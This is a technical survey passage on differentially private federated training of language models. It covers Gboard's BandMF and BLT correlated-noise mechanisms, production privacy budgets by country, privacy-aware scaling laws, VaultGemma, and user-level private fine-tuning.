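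Meta's experiments raise a concern about systems like Google's, which select more phones than they need and drop the slowest. Slow phones often hold the most text. When Meta's system dropped them, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 47.8 to 73.2 for the users with the most data. A later Meta system, described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), lets analysts set privacy parameters, but Meta designed it to collect statistics in one or a few rounds, not to train models.

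Apple's early approach was local differential privacy. Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018) argued in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* for very large privacy parameters, because the usual ones made training large models impractical. Such parameters give a weak formal guarantee, but the aim was to stop an attacker from reconstructing someone's data.

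Xu, Song and colleagues (2022) describe the closest published counterpart to Gboard's models in *Training Large-Vocabulary Neural Language Models by Private Federated Learning for Resource-Constrained Devices*. They trained a language model for speech recognition in Apple's virtual assistant, first in simulation and then on real devices. The starting model got 4.29% of words wrong, and ordinary training on a server reduced this to 3.97%. Private training on real devices reduced it to 4.12% to 4.13%, about half the improvement from server training.

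The Apple paper states a budget of ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁶. But the calculation uses privacy amplification and assumes that every device has the same fixed 0.2% chance of joining each round, an assumption Google's team could not justify for real phones. Huba and colleagues describe Apple's system as selecting devices by "passive probabilistic selection", which may come closer to a random draw than Google's scheduling does, though phones still have to be available. The δ is also 10,000 times as large as Google's, so the ε of 2 is not directly comparable with Gboard's figures.

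*Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent Apple project that trained a model to choose which app should handle a spoken request. In a two-week test on about 15 million devices, the assistant asked users to clarify their choice 15.6% less often. Ji and colleagues give ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for their simulations but state no privacy budget for the training on users' devices.

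## 2023 to 2025: better correlated noise through matrix factorization

Tree aggregation uses one fixed pattern for cancelling noise from earlier rounds. From 2022, researchers at Google wrote the pattern as a matrix C and searched for the C that gives the most accurate running sums at a given level of privacy. Their first method for phones, BandMF, cut the ρ of a Spanish Gboard model from 0.52 to 0.24 in 2023. Its successor, BLT, gives similar results with much less memory and does not need an accurate forecast of how training will go.

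### Running sums as a matrix product

Let X be a matrix with one row for each of the T rounds and one column per model parameter. Row t holds U_t, the sum of the clipped updates in round t. Let A be the T × T matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Then row t of AX is the running sum S_t = U_1 + … + U_t, which determines the model after round t.

Now write A as a product of two matrices, A = BC. The server could add independent noise to CX and multiply the result by B:

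B(CX + ζZ) = AX + ζBZ.

Z has the same shape as X, and its entries are independent normal numbers with standard deviation z. Because B = AC⁻¹, the same result can be written as

A(X + ζC⁻¹Z).

The server therefore doesn't need to compute CX. It adds row t of ζC⁻¹Z to U_t and otherwise trains as usual. When C is lower triangular, with zeros above the diagonal, C⁻¹ is too, so the noise for each round uses only random numbers drawn up to that round. The entries of C⁻¹ below the diagonal are mostly negative, so each round's noise cancels part of the noise added earlier.

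For privacy, only CX + ζZ matters, because everything else follows from it without using the data again. This is a single large Gaussian mechanism. If one device can change CX by at most ζ · sens(C), then

ρ = sens(C)² / (2z²).

Each update depends on earlier noisy models, so changing one person's data also changes everyone else's later updates. Pillutla and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise, the privacy guarantee is the same as if the later updates had been fixed in advance. This is not true of every kind of noise.

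Different choices of C give the familiar methods:

- If C is the identity matrix, every round gets fresh, independent noise, as in DP-FedAvg.
- If C = A, the server adds fresh noise to each running sum. A contribution in the first round then changes all T sums, so its sensitivity is √T. After T rounds this is no better than independent noise.
- For tree aggregation, C has one row per node and one column per round, with a 1 wherever the node covers the round. With eight rounds, C has 15 rows, and B selects the nodes that make up each running sum. This C is not square, so a pseudo-inverse takes the place of C⁻¹. Using it amounts to reading the tree in the most precise way possible.

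### What repeated contributions cost

Suppose a device contributes in a set of rounds π. In the worst case, all its updates have length ζ and point in the same direction, so CX changes by ζ times the sum of the columns of C for those rounds. With G = CᵀC, this gives

sens(C)² = max over allowed π of Σ G_ij, summed over all i and j in π.

G_ij measures how much contributions in rounds i and j overlap. For the tree, it is the number of nodes that cover both rounds. In the eight-round tree, each round lies under four nodes. Rounds 1 and 5 share one node, so the squared sensitivity for a user who contributes in both is 4 + 4 + 2 × 1 = 10. Rounds 1 and 2 share three nodes, so the same calculation gives 14. Counting node by node gives the same totals.

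Under minimum separation, π can be any set of rounds at least b apart, up to the maximum number of participations k. The number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so software cannot check them one by one.

The formula also requires G to have no negative entries. If some overlaps are negative, updates that point in opposite directions can produce a higher sensitivity than updates that agree, and the software would have to try every combination of signs. In *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning*, Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues (2022) showed that computing the sensitivity of an arbitrary matrix can be NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known. They had also expected that checking updates with one parameter would cover updates with millions, but they found a counterexample. They avoided both problems by allowing only matrices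 for which G has no negative entries.

### The error to minimise

The noise in S_t has standard deviation ζz times the length of row t of B. For a target ρ, the server needs z = sens(C)/√(2ρ). The root-mean-square noise over all T running sums is therefore

(ζ/√(2ρ)) · sens(C) · √(Σ B_ij² / T).

Stronger cancellation shrinks the entries of B but raises the sensitivity. If round 2 cancels some of the noise from round 1, it also reveals something about that noise, which helps an attacker uncover the round 1 updates. The best matrix minimises the product of the sensitivity and the size of B's entries. Some researchers minimise the noise in the worst round instead of the average across rounds, and nobody has established which better predicts a model's accuracy.

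Pillutla and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with 40 training steps on a two-parameter problem. At equal privacy, correlated noise raised the error in individual updates from 1.10 to 1.70 but lowered the error in the running sums from 6.02 to 2.34.

In 2022, Sergey Denisov and other Google researchers computed the best matrices for users who contribute only once. Choquette-Choo and colleagues extended this to training with several passes through the data. Multiplying C by a constant does not change the error, so they fixed the sensitivity at 1 and searched for the G that minimises the trace of AᵀAG⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries). This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

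Their method assumes that each user returns after exactly b rounds. On the StackOverflow benchmark, with 1,000 users per round, one pass took 342 rounds and six passes took 2,052. In the best matrix for this schedule, columns 342 rounds apart have no overlap, so a returning user's contributions do not reinforce one another. At ε = 8.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the model's accuracy was within a relative 2% of the accuracy without privacy.

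Phones cannot follow such a schedule, because each phone would have to be idle, charging and on Wi-Fi in one particular round. The search was also slow: it took 24 hours for 8,192 rounds and became impractical near 10,000, although keyboard models rarely need more than 4,000.

### BandMF

Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to phones in *(Amplified) Banded Matrix Factorization*. They required only a minimum separation, so a phone may return at any time after b rounds.

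In BandMF, C is zero except on the main diagonal and the b̂ − 1 diagonals just below it. A contribution in round i therefore affects only rows i to i + b̂ − 1 of CX. If a phone's contributions are at least b̂ rounds apart, no two of them affect the same row, so the overlaps between them are zero.

The search also requires every column of C to have length 1. The squared sensitivity is then k, the number of contributions, for every allowed pattern. For the same z, ρ = k/(2z²), as with independent noise, but the running sums are far more accurate. The software no longer needs to compute a sensitivity during the search, because it only has to fix the diagonal of G at 1.

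In a simulation on StackOverflow, the team trained for 2,052 rounds, and each user contributed at most six times, at least 342 rounds apart. None of the methods used privacy amplification. For each method, the table gives the noise in the running sums at equal privacy, relative to the noise with the best matrix for a fixed schedule. It also gives the test accuracy at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Noise scheme | Relative noise | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 4 |
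| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 9.63 | 16.69% | 19.81% |
| Tree, read as precisely as possible | 1.53 | 21.25% | 23.62% |
| Multi-epoch matrix of 2022 | 1.14 | 21.92% | 24.02% |
| BandMF, 342 bands | 1.05 | 22.05% | 24.16% |

Most of the improvement over independent noise comes from correlating the noise in any way, as even the tree does. BandMF adds another 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. The multi-epoch matrix was the best one for a fixed schedule, but its sensitivity rises by up to about 15% when users may return at any time after 342 rounds. BandMF is only 5% worse than the ideal, so a better matrix could improve little on this measure. Narrowing the band increases the loss, with a relative noise of 1.27 at 128 bands.

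The production test used a Spanish next-word model with about 2.4 million parameters. Google trained it once with tree aggregation and once with BandMF, each time for 2,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round. The team matched the noise in the running sums so that any improvement would appear as stronger privacy rather than higher accuracy. BandMF lowered ρ from 0.52 to 0.24, and ε from 6.69 to 4.35 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

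The accuracy curve for BandMF was also slightly higher, but only that run lowered the learning rate towards the end, which may explain the difference. The separations were almost equal, 390 rounds for the tree and 385 for BandMF, so they do not explain the lower ρ. The production run used a low-memory version of the tree that is less precise than the simulated one, but the gain is still about what the simulation suggests. For equal noise in the running sums, ρ is proportional to the square of the relative noise, so the simulated noise levels imply a reduction in ρ by a factor of (1.53/1.05)², or about 2.1. The reduction in production was 0.52/0.24, or about 2.2.

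### Guessing the future and storing the past

For the Spanish run, the team had designed the matrix for a separation of 400 rounds, but the phones' timers measure hours rather than rounds, and the smallest separation was 385. Contributions could then overlap, so the simple rule for sensitivity no longer applied. Choquette-Choo and colleagues had to use a general upper bound, which software can compute for any matrix by adding the absolute values of the overlaps.

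A small miss like this weakens the privacy guarantee only slightly, but a large one weakens it a lot. This makes band width hard to choose, because wide bands give stronger guarantees if phones really do wait that long but quickly lose their advantage if they don't. Developers must also fix the number of rounds in advance, because nobody has worked out how to continue a BandMF run past the last row of its matrix. They can design a matrix for more rounds than they expect and stop early, but larger matrices take longer to compute.

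BandMF's other weakness is its memory use. To generate the noise for a round, the server needs the noise from up to b̂ − 1 earlier rounds, and each of these vectors is as large as the model. With 2.4 million parameters and 400 bands, the server stores about 960 million numbers, or 3.8 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the model itself takes under 10 megabytes. A model with 6.4 million parameters and 1,000 bands needs about 26 gigabytes. McMahan and colleagues cite memory use as a reason production teams used BandMF less often than tree aggregation.

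Two papers from 2024 made the matrices easier to compute. One of them, published as *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (McKenna, 2025), puts the limits of the original BandMF at about 10,000 steps and 10 million parameters. Both papers use Toeplitz matrices, in which every column contains the same sequence of numbers, shifted down one row from the column before. A banded Toeplitz matrix therefore has only b̂ different numbers to optimise, however many rounds there are.

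Nikita Kalinin and Christoph Lampert removed the search in *Banded Square Root Matrix Factorization for Differentially Private Model Training* (2024). They took the square root of A and kept only the first b̂ diagonals of the result. The columns of the square root begin 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16. McKenna found that the banded square root gave more noise than the optimised matrices in every setting tested. Neither approach reduces the number of noise vectors the server must store.

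### BLT

The buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) mechanism replaces the stored noise vectors with a few running summaries called buffers. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for training in which each user contributes once. Later that year, McMahan and colleagues extended it to repeated contributions and used it in Gboard.

Every column of C starts with a 1 on the diagonal. The number i places below it is

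c_i = Σ_j ω_j θ_j^(i−1),

with one term for each buffer j. The decay θ_j, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the buffer forgets, and the weight ω_j sets how strongly it affects the noise.

Let Z_t be the fresh noise for round t, Ẑ_t the correlated noise that the server actually uses, and H_j the contents of buffer j, which start at zero. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It draws Z_t and subtracts the weighted buffers: Ẑ_t = Z_t − Σ_j ω_j H_j,t−1.
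2. It adds ζẐ_t to the sum of the clipped updates.
3. It shrinks each buffer and adds the new noise to it: H_j,t = θ_j H_j,t−1 + Ẑ_t.

The simplest case has one buffer with θ = ω = 0.5. The new contents of the buffer are 0.5H_t−1 + Z_t − 0.5H_t−1. The old contents cancel, so the buffer always holds just the latest fresh noise, Z_t. Each round then subtracts half of the previous round's fresh noise:

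| Round | Noise added in the round | Noise in the running sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Z₁ | Z₁ |
| 2 | Z₂ − ½Z₁ | Z₂ + ½Z₁ |
| 3 | Z₃ − ½Z₂ | Z₃ + ½Z₂ + ½Z₁ |
| 4 | Z₄ − ½Z₃ | Z₄ + ½Z₃ + ½Z₂ + ½Z₁ |

After 100 rounds, the running sum contains one full noise vector and 99 scaled by half. Its noise is √(1 + 99 × 0.25) ≈ 5.07 times that of a single vector, compared with √100 = 10 for independent noise.

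The cancellation increases the sensitivity. The columns of C are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their squares sum to about 1.33. For a single contribution, the sensitivity is the square root of this sum, about 1.15 instead of 1, so z must be 15% larger for the same privacy guarantee. This raises the error from 5.07 to about 5.9, still well below 10.

The next table shows how the two effects compete at other parameter values. It gives the noise after 100 rounds for one contribution, with both parameters equal. The last column is in units of ζ/√(2ρ).

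| θ and ω | Sensitivity | Noise in the running sum for z = 1 | Error at equal privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent noise) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 5.07 | 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 6.60 | 1.00 | 6.6 |

In this one-buffer family, the smallest possible error grows with the fourth root of the number of rounds, according to Pillutla and colleagues. With more buffers, the matrix can combine short and long memories and have much lower error in long runs.

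Google's default BLT has four buffers, so eight numbers define the whole matrix, whereas a BandMF matrix for 2,000 rounds and 400 bands has about 720,000 entries. The default decays are about 0.491, 0.899, 0.994 and almost 1. Noise in the first three buffers halves after about 1, 6.5 and 124 rounds, while noise in the fourth barely decays. For a model with 6.4 million parameters, the buffers take up about 100 megabytes. Tree aggregation needs more than four vectors for 2,000 rounds.

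Sensitivity is also easy to calculate. Because the numbers in each column never increase from top to bottom, sensitivity is highest when a user contributes as early and as often as the rules allow, in rounds 1, 1 + b, 1 + 2b and so on. The software adds up the columns for those rounds and calculates the length of the resulting vector. For the Brazilian model described below, the published parameters give a squared sensitivity of about 3.36 for a single contribution. With z = 8.681, ρ = 3.36/(2 × 8.681²) ≈ 0.0223, which matches the published value.

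A run can also continue for any number of rounds, because the recurrence has no last row.

### Comparison on StackOverflow

McMahan and colleagues repeated the BandMF simulation with 2,052 rounds, six contributions and a separation of 342, changing only the noise.

| Noise scheme | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BandMF, 342 bands | 23.21% | 24.86% |
| BLT, three buffers, designed for six contributions | 23.13% | 24.87% |
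| BLT, two buffers, designed for one contribution | 22.37% | 24.64% |
| Tree, read as precisely as possible | 22.54% | 24.47% |

BLT matched BandMF to within a tenth of a percentage point while storing 114 times fewer noise vectors. The conditions suited BandMF because the researchers knew the number of rounds and the separation exactly. The third row shows that the extension to repeated contributions mattered, especially at ε = 2. A fourth or fifth buffer brought no further improvement.

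The results make the tree look slightly better than it is. McMahan and colleagues used a version with no known memory-efficient implementation. They also calculated its sensitivity for only one participation pattern, which they believe is the worst.

They then calculated the noise for other separations without training any models. For 2,000 rounds and two contributions, a BLT designed for a separation of 400 had less noise than a 400-band BandMF matrix when the true separation was below 390 or above 700, and slightly more in between. BandMF does badly at long separations because all its columns have the same length. With BLT, contributions near the end of training have less sensitivity because their columns are cut short.

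Researchers disagree about whether BLT is also better than banded Toeplitz matrices. McMahan and colleagues found BLT comparable or better when the separation varied. McKenna reports that a simple fix makes the banded matrices robust to a wrong guess of the separation, with less noise than BLT at every separation tested. When training goes as planned, the original BandMF remains one of the strongest methods. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) compared banded and related methods, but not BLT, and found that BandMF had the lowest error without amplification for 2,048 steps and eight contributions. BLT may not have the lowest noise, so its clearest advantages are its low memory use and simplicity.

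### Four countries in production

McMahan and colleagues next trained Gboard models with about 6.4 million parameters, comparing BLT with BandMF in Spain and Brazil, and with tree aggregation in Indonesia and Portugal. The models are trained to predict the next word, but the app uses them to help correct and suggest words, so the team ran live experiments to measure how many words users modified (fewer is better) and how many they typed per minute. The last two columns show the change from the same country's baseline model.

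| Country and method | Noise multiplier z | Separation | ρ | ε | Accuracy | Words modified | Words per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain, BandMF | 1.411 | 296 | 0.29 | 4.82 | 14.07% | baseline | baseline |
| Spain, BLT | 7.379 | 300 | 0.16 | 3.46 | 13.98% | −0.38% | +0.13% |
| Indonesia, tree | 7 | 437 | 0.94 | 9.29 | 5.80% | baseline | baseline |
| Indonesia, BLT | 7.379 | 447 | 0.20 | 3.93 | 5.87% | −0.09% | +0.07% |
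| Brazil, BandMF | 4.523 | 2,001 | 0.0245 | 1.32 | 13.77% | baseline | baseline |
| Brazil, BLT | 8.681 | 2,001 | 0.0223 | 1.25 | 13.86% | +0.04% | +0.04% |
| Brazil, BLT, larger cohort | 16.1 | 1,181 | 0.0140 | 0.98 | 13.96% | +0.13% | +0.18% |
| Portugal, tree | 7 | 91 | 1.33 | 11.27 | 13.58% | baseline | baseline |
| Portugal, BLT | 3.12 | 92 | 1.11 | 10.19 | 13.76% | −0.38% | −0.24% |
| Portugal, BLT, larger cohort | 5.5 | 49 | 0.75 | 8.19 | 13.66% | −0.07% | −0.12% |

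Each method scales its matrix differently, so noise multipliers cannot be compared between methods. For example, a BLT with z = 7.379 does not add five times as much noise as BandMF with z = 1.411.

The comparison with the tree is cleanest for Indonesia, where the separations were nearly equal and accuracy did not suffer. There, ρ fell by almost four-fifths. Some of that drop came from adding more noise, which the model happened to tolerate, rather than from the better matrix. The published BLT parameters imply that after 2,000 rounds the noise in the running sum is about 15 times the clip norm. For the tree with z = 7, it is about 12 times the clip norm if the server uses the memory-efficient form of Honaker's method. If the BLT noise had been scaled down to match, ρ would have been about 0.3, less than a third of the tree's value.

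The Spanish result depends on a wrong forecast. The team designed both matrices for a separation of 400, but the actual separation was only about 300, which hurts BandMF more. This is a fair test of how the methods perform on real phones, but it doesn't show that BLT is better when the forecast is right. The researchers again did not match the noise in the running sums. They set BLT's noise to reach a target guarantee, so the comparison depends on the models having similar accuracy.

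In Brazil, by contrast, the team underestimated the separation between contributions from the same phone. They planned for 1,000 rounds and got 2,001, so no phone contributed twice in 2,000 rounds. BLT and BandMF then gave almost the same guarantee.

The runs that tested whether noise and cohort size can grow together used larger cohorts than their baselines, as well as a different method. Their lower ρ comes mainly from the extra phones rather than from BLT.

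Most differences in accuracy are too small to interpret. In the first two Brazilian runs, for example, accuracy varied between neighbouring rounds by 0.25 to 0.36 percentage points, several times the gap between the methods. McMahan and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the live experiments, in which every change was under 0.4%. The results support the claim that BLT strengthened privacy without noticeable harm to users, but not the claim that it improved typing.

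The team also used these runs to estimate guarantees for cohort sizes and separations it did not try, assuming that accuracy stays the same when noise and cohort size grow together. Large cohorts gave stronger guarantees than small cohorts with longer separations. The gap between BLT and BandMF was small wherever the separation matched the forecast.

### From experiments to launches

The models that users received were not always the ones with the strongest guarantees. In Brazil, Google launched a BLT model with ε = 1.234, not the experimental one with ε = 0.98. McMahan and colleagues list these launches, all with δ = 10⁻¹⁰:

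| Launched model | ε | ρ | Earlier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 1.234 | 0.022 | not stated |
| Indonesian, Indonesia | 2.74 | 0.099 | no differential privacy |
| Spanish, Spain | 4 | 0.202 | ε = 9.01 |
| English | 4.84 | 0.29 | not stated |
| Spanish, Argentina | 5.73 | 0.392 | not stated |
| Spanish, other Latin American countries | 6.84 | 0.54 | not stated |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 8.19 | 0.749 | ε = 9.56 |
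| Spanish, Mexico | 11.58 | 1.39 | not stated |

In Portugal, users of the new model modified 0.91% fewer words than before, even though its privacy guarantee was stronger. The Indonesian model performed about as well as the non-private model it replaced, but it had a new vocabulary, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise.

For the English model and the three Spanish models in Latin America, the team reused the default matrix with z = 7.379 instead of designing a new one for each population, but this does not guarantee a small ε. The Mexican model's ρ of 1.39 is a weaker guarantee than the ε of 8.9 that Google announced in 2022 for its first certified Spanish model, which used tree aggregation. That ρ implies a squared sensitivity of about 151, compared with about 22 in the Indonesian experiment with the same matrix and noise multiplier. Mexican phones must therefore have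 been able to contribute more often, at shorter intervals, or both. McMahan and colleagues do not explain why.

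## 2022 to 2026: how model size changes the price of privacy

The Gboard models with published guarantees all have fewer than seven million parameters. Larger models usually predict better, but differential privacy adds noise to every parameter, so a larger model receives more noise in total. Experiments since 2022 show that a larger model can still do better if enough people contribute. They also show that, for the same amount of computation, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one.

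### Mostly vocabulary

The Gboard models of Xu and colleagues have a single LSTM layer of 670 units and two embeddings for each vocabulary word. Each embedding is a list of 96 numbers that represents the word. The models use one embedding when the word appears in the text so far and the other to score it as the next word. Together, the two embeddings add 192 parameters per vocabulary word.

| Vocabulary | All parameters | Parameters in embeddings | Share |
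| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 words | 2.4 million | 1.92 million | 80% |
| 20,000 words | 4.4 million | 3.84 million | 87% |
| 30,000 words | 6.4 million | 5.76 million | 90% |

The rest of the network has only about half a million parameters at every model size, so the largest model has a bigger vocabulary than the smallest but no more capacity to process a sentence.

Xu and colleagues found that models using the same embedding for a word as input and output were hard to fine-tune after pretraining, so they used separate embeddings. This probably explains most of the increase from 1.3 million parameters in the 2022 Spanish model to 2.4 million in theirs.

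### When the noise is longer than the signal

With independent noise, the noise vector is about z√d clip norms long, or about 17,700 for z = 7 and 6.4 million parameters. The updates from a cohort of 6,500 phones sum to at most 6,500 clip norms, and only if they all point in exactly the same direction. The noise in a round is therefore at least 2.7 times as long as the signal.

Training still works because the noise along any one direction is much smaller, with a standard deviation of 7 clip norms regardless of how many parameters the model has. If each update has only 1% of its length in a direction that would improve the model for everyone, 6,500 updates together move the model 65 clip norms in that direction, about nine times the standard deviation of the noise there.

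The rest of the noise is spread over millions of other directions, and the harm it does depends on how sensitive the model is to them. If the noise in each parameter has standard deviation s, the expected increase in prediction error is roughly

½ s² (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_d),

where h_i measures how sharply the error curves upward when parameter i changes. If all parameters were equally sensitive, doubling their number would double the harm. But the embedding of a rare word affects few predictions, so its h is small. Adding 20,000 rare words to the vocabulary should therefore do much less harm than the four million extra parameters suggest.

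Whether a larger model will do worse therefore depends not just on its number of parameters, but also on how many people contribute, which parameters are sensitive, and how much better than a smaller model it would be without noise.

### Larger models on phones

In *Scaling Language Model Size in Cross-Device Federated Learning*, Ro, Breiner and colleagues (2022) measured how much a larger model helps without added noise. In simulations on StackOverflow, they compared models of 4 to 5 million parameters with models of 19 to 21 million, training each for 10,000 rounds with 800 users per round. They tested LSTMs, Transformers (the design behind large language models) and Conformers, which add convolution layers to a Transformer. The large Transformer and Conformer had 11% lower perplexity than the small LSTMs common in earlier work.

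Larger models require phones to send and receive more data. With 21 million parameters at four bytes each, a phone downloads 84 megabytes and uploads another 84 each round. Ro and colleagues found that two bytes per parameter for downloads and one byte for uploads worked just as well. When each phone also trained only 40% of the parameters, uploads shrank to a tenth of their original size.

None of these runs used differential privacy, and the savings in communication would not automatically reduce the noise. For example, if different phones train different parts of the model, the noise still has to cover all the parameters. Training time is also a problem, because longer training gives phones more chances to contribute. The large Conformer overtook the large LSTM only after 4,000 rounds, which is more than any of the 2023 Gboard runs described above. Pretraining shortened the training considerably.

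Changing a model's design can also help without making it larger. Ro, Bhojanapalli and colleagues modified the activation functions in the type of LSTM that Gboard uses in *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024). The new version learned faster and performed better in large-scale federated experiments, and the results suggested a better tradeoff between privacy and accuracy.

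### A scaling law with privacy in it

Scaling laws predict how well a language model will perform from its size and the amount of training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, added privacy and the number of contributors to the calculation. They used BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. Their method has three steps:

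1. Train models of different sizes with 18 levels of noise and with none. This gives the prediction error as a function L(d, T, z/m), where d is the model size, T the number of training steps, and z/m the noise in the average update, measured in clip norms.
2. For a given ε and number of people N, use accounting software to find the noise multiplier z for each possible combination of m and T.
3. Calculate the computation for each combination as 6·d·m·S·T operations, where S is the length of each text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Among the combinations that cost the same, choose the one with the lowest predicted error.

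The table shows the best model size at the point where more computation stops helping much, with the predicted error in brackets. All values are for δ = 10⁻⁸.

| People | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 4.6 million (7.28) | 4.6 million (6.65) | 17 million (5.60) |
| 1 million | 4.6 million (5.89) | 19 million (4.62) | 17 million (3.61) |
| 10 million | 17 million (3.73) | 49 million (2.81) | 70 million (2.15) |
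| 100 million | 130 million (2.26) | 330 million (1.66) | 330 million (1.32) |

Increasing the number of people tenfold reduces the error about as much as increasing ε sixteenfold. Where the best model size found was 4.6 million parameters, the true optimum may be smaller, because that is close to the smallest size tested.

For ε between 1 and 10, the best models are roughly 10 to 50 times smaller than under non-private scaling laws. McKenna and colleagues estimate that a billion-parameter model would be best with data from about a billion people, ε ≈ 10 and 10²³ training operations. Even with a guarantee as weak as ε = 1,000, the best ratio of training text to model size was closer to that for ε = 1 than to the non-private one.

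More computation eventually stops helping. Larger batches spread the noise over more people, but they also weaken the privacy amplification from random sampling, which eventually offsets the gain. With N people and T training steps, returns start to diminish at a batch size of about N√(ε/T). For ten million people, ε = 4 and 11,000 steps, this is about 190,000 people per step, close to the 220,000 in the best configuration.

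For a population of ten million, which is within Gboard's range, the table suggests models of 17 million to 49 million parameters, several times larger than Gboard's. But this assumes 78,000 to 220,000 randomly chosen people in each of about 10,000 steps, whereas Gboard typically trains on 6,500 phones per round for a few thousand rounds at most. The limits of training on phones therefore seem to constrain Gboard's model size at least as much as privacy does.

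Each person in this study supplies one text, so protecting an example is the same as protecting a person. McKenna and colleagues argue that, because no run repeated an example, their runs best represent user-level training in which each person has an endless supply of new text.

The function L should keep roughly the same form for user-level privacy, since it depends on the amount of noise and not on whom the noise protects. The second step does not work for phones because it relies on random sampling. The exact numbers may also change if each user runs several local training steps or if the noise is correlated, since the study tested neither case.

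The predictions for large batches are also extrapolations, because every main run used batches of 1,024. In a separate test at medium and high noise, smaller batches unexpectedly gave lower error for the same z/m, a result McKenna and colleagues could not fully explain.

Federated training may favour smaller models even without privacy noise. *Scaling Law Analysis in Federated Learning* (2025) derives an upper bound on a model's error and finds that, for fixed total computation, the model size minimising this bound falls as the number of clients rises. With privacy noise, more people allow a larger model, but only because computation can grow with the number of people.

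### A billion parameters, but no guarantee for users

Google then used a revised version of the law to plan a much larger model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters, trained from scratch with differential privacy on web documents, code and scientific articles. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The law predicted the final training error to within 1%.

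VaultGemma's training used z ≈ 0.61, 100,000 steps and about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. That comes to 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20 or so without privacy. The noise vector was about 19,400 clip norms long, only slightly longer than in the Gboard example above, but the sum of the clipped gradients could reach 518,000 clip norms. As a fraction of the largest possible gradient sum, VaultGemma's noise was about 1/70 of that in the Gboard example, even though VaultGemma had over 150 times as many parameters.

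Its accuracy is still far below that of a recent non-private model of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, without privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Part of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 training recipe rather than from privacy. Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma with about a million samples of its training data and found no memorised text, whereas all the non-private Gemma models had memorised some.

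The guarantee protects a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate unit. Under the group-privacy rule, a one-sequence document with seven copies has a weaker guarantee of ε = 14 and δ ≈ 0.0009. Someone who has written hundreds of web pages has no useful guarantee. VaultGemma therefore shows that private training works at this scale without showing that it can protect users.

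### Fine-tuning with protection for users

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of protecting all of a user's data when training on a server. Both first limit how many examples each user can supply.

Example-level sampling puts everyone's examples in one pool, draws random batches from it and clips the gradient of each example separately. Several of one user's examples can land in the same batch, so the noise has to cover their combined effect. The usual group-privacy rule overstates the privacy risk, because a batch is unlikely to contain many examples from the same user. Charles and colleagues derived an exact calculation, which allows less noise for the same guarantee.

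User-level sampling picks users at random, averages the gradients of each user's examples and clips that average. Ponomareva and colleagues note that this is close to DP-FedAvg with a single local training step. User-level sampling requires more changes to the training software, which has to track who wrote each example.

With the exact calculation, example-level sampling did better in some settings, but user-level sampling did better when each user had diverse examples. A likely reason is that averaging varied examples gives a more reliable direction than any one of them, while averaging near-copies adds little. According to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), example-level sampling can be better when users have few examples or computation is limited.

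Charles and colleagues ran experiments with up to hundreds of millions of parameters and hundreds of thousands of users. User-level protection is therefore feasible for models far larger than Gboard's, at least on a server that can choose users at random. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison for text generation.

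### Low-rank adapters

A developer can also fine-tune a large model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, rank-8 adapters have about 16,000 trainable parameters instead of about a million. With the same z and clip norm, this reduces the norm of the noise vector to about one-eighth.

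But multiplying the two matrices also multiplies their noise. If B and A contain noise N_B and N_A, the product is

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + B·N_A + N_B·A + N_B·N_A.

The last term grows with the square of the noise level. In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that noise disturbed adapters less than the full matrix at low levels, but more at high levels. They address this by training B and A in alternate steps, so that each step adds noise to only one of them, and by smoothing the noisy gradients.

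*Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (Tran, Milanova and Patterson, 2026) addresses a related problem, which is that averaging clients' B and A matrices separately does not give the average of their products. In this method, the server multiplies each client's pair, clips and averages the products, and splits the result into two new matrices while adding noise.

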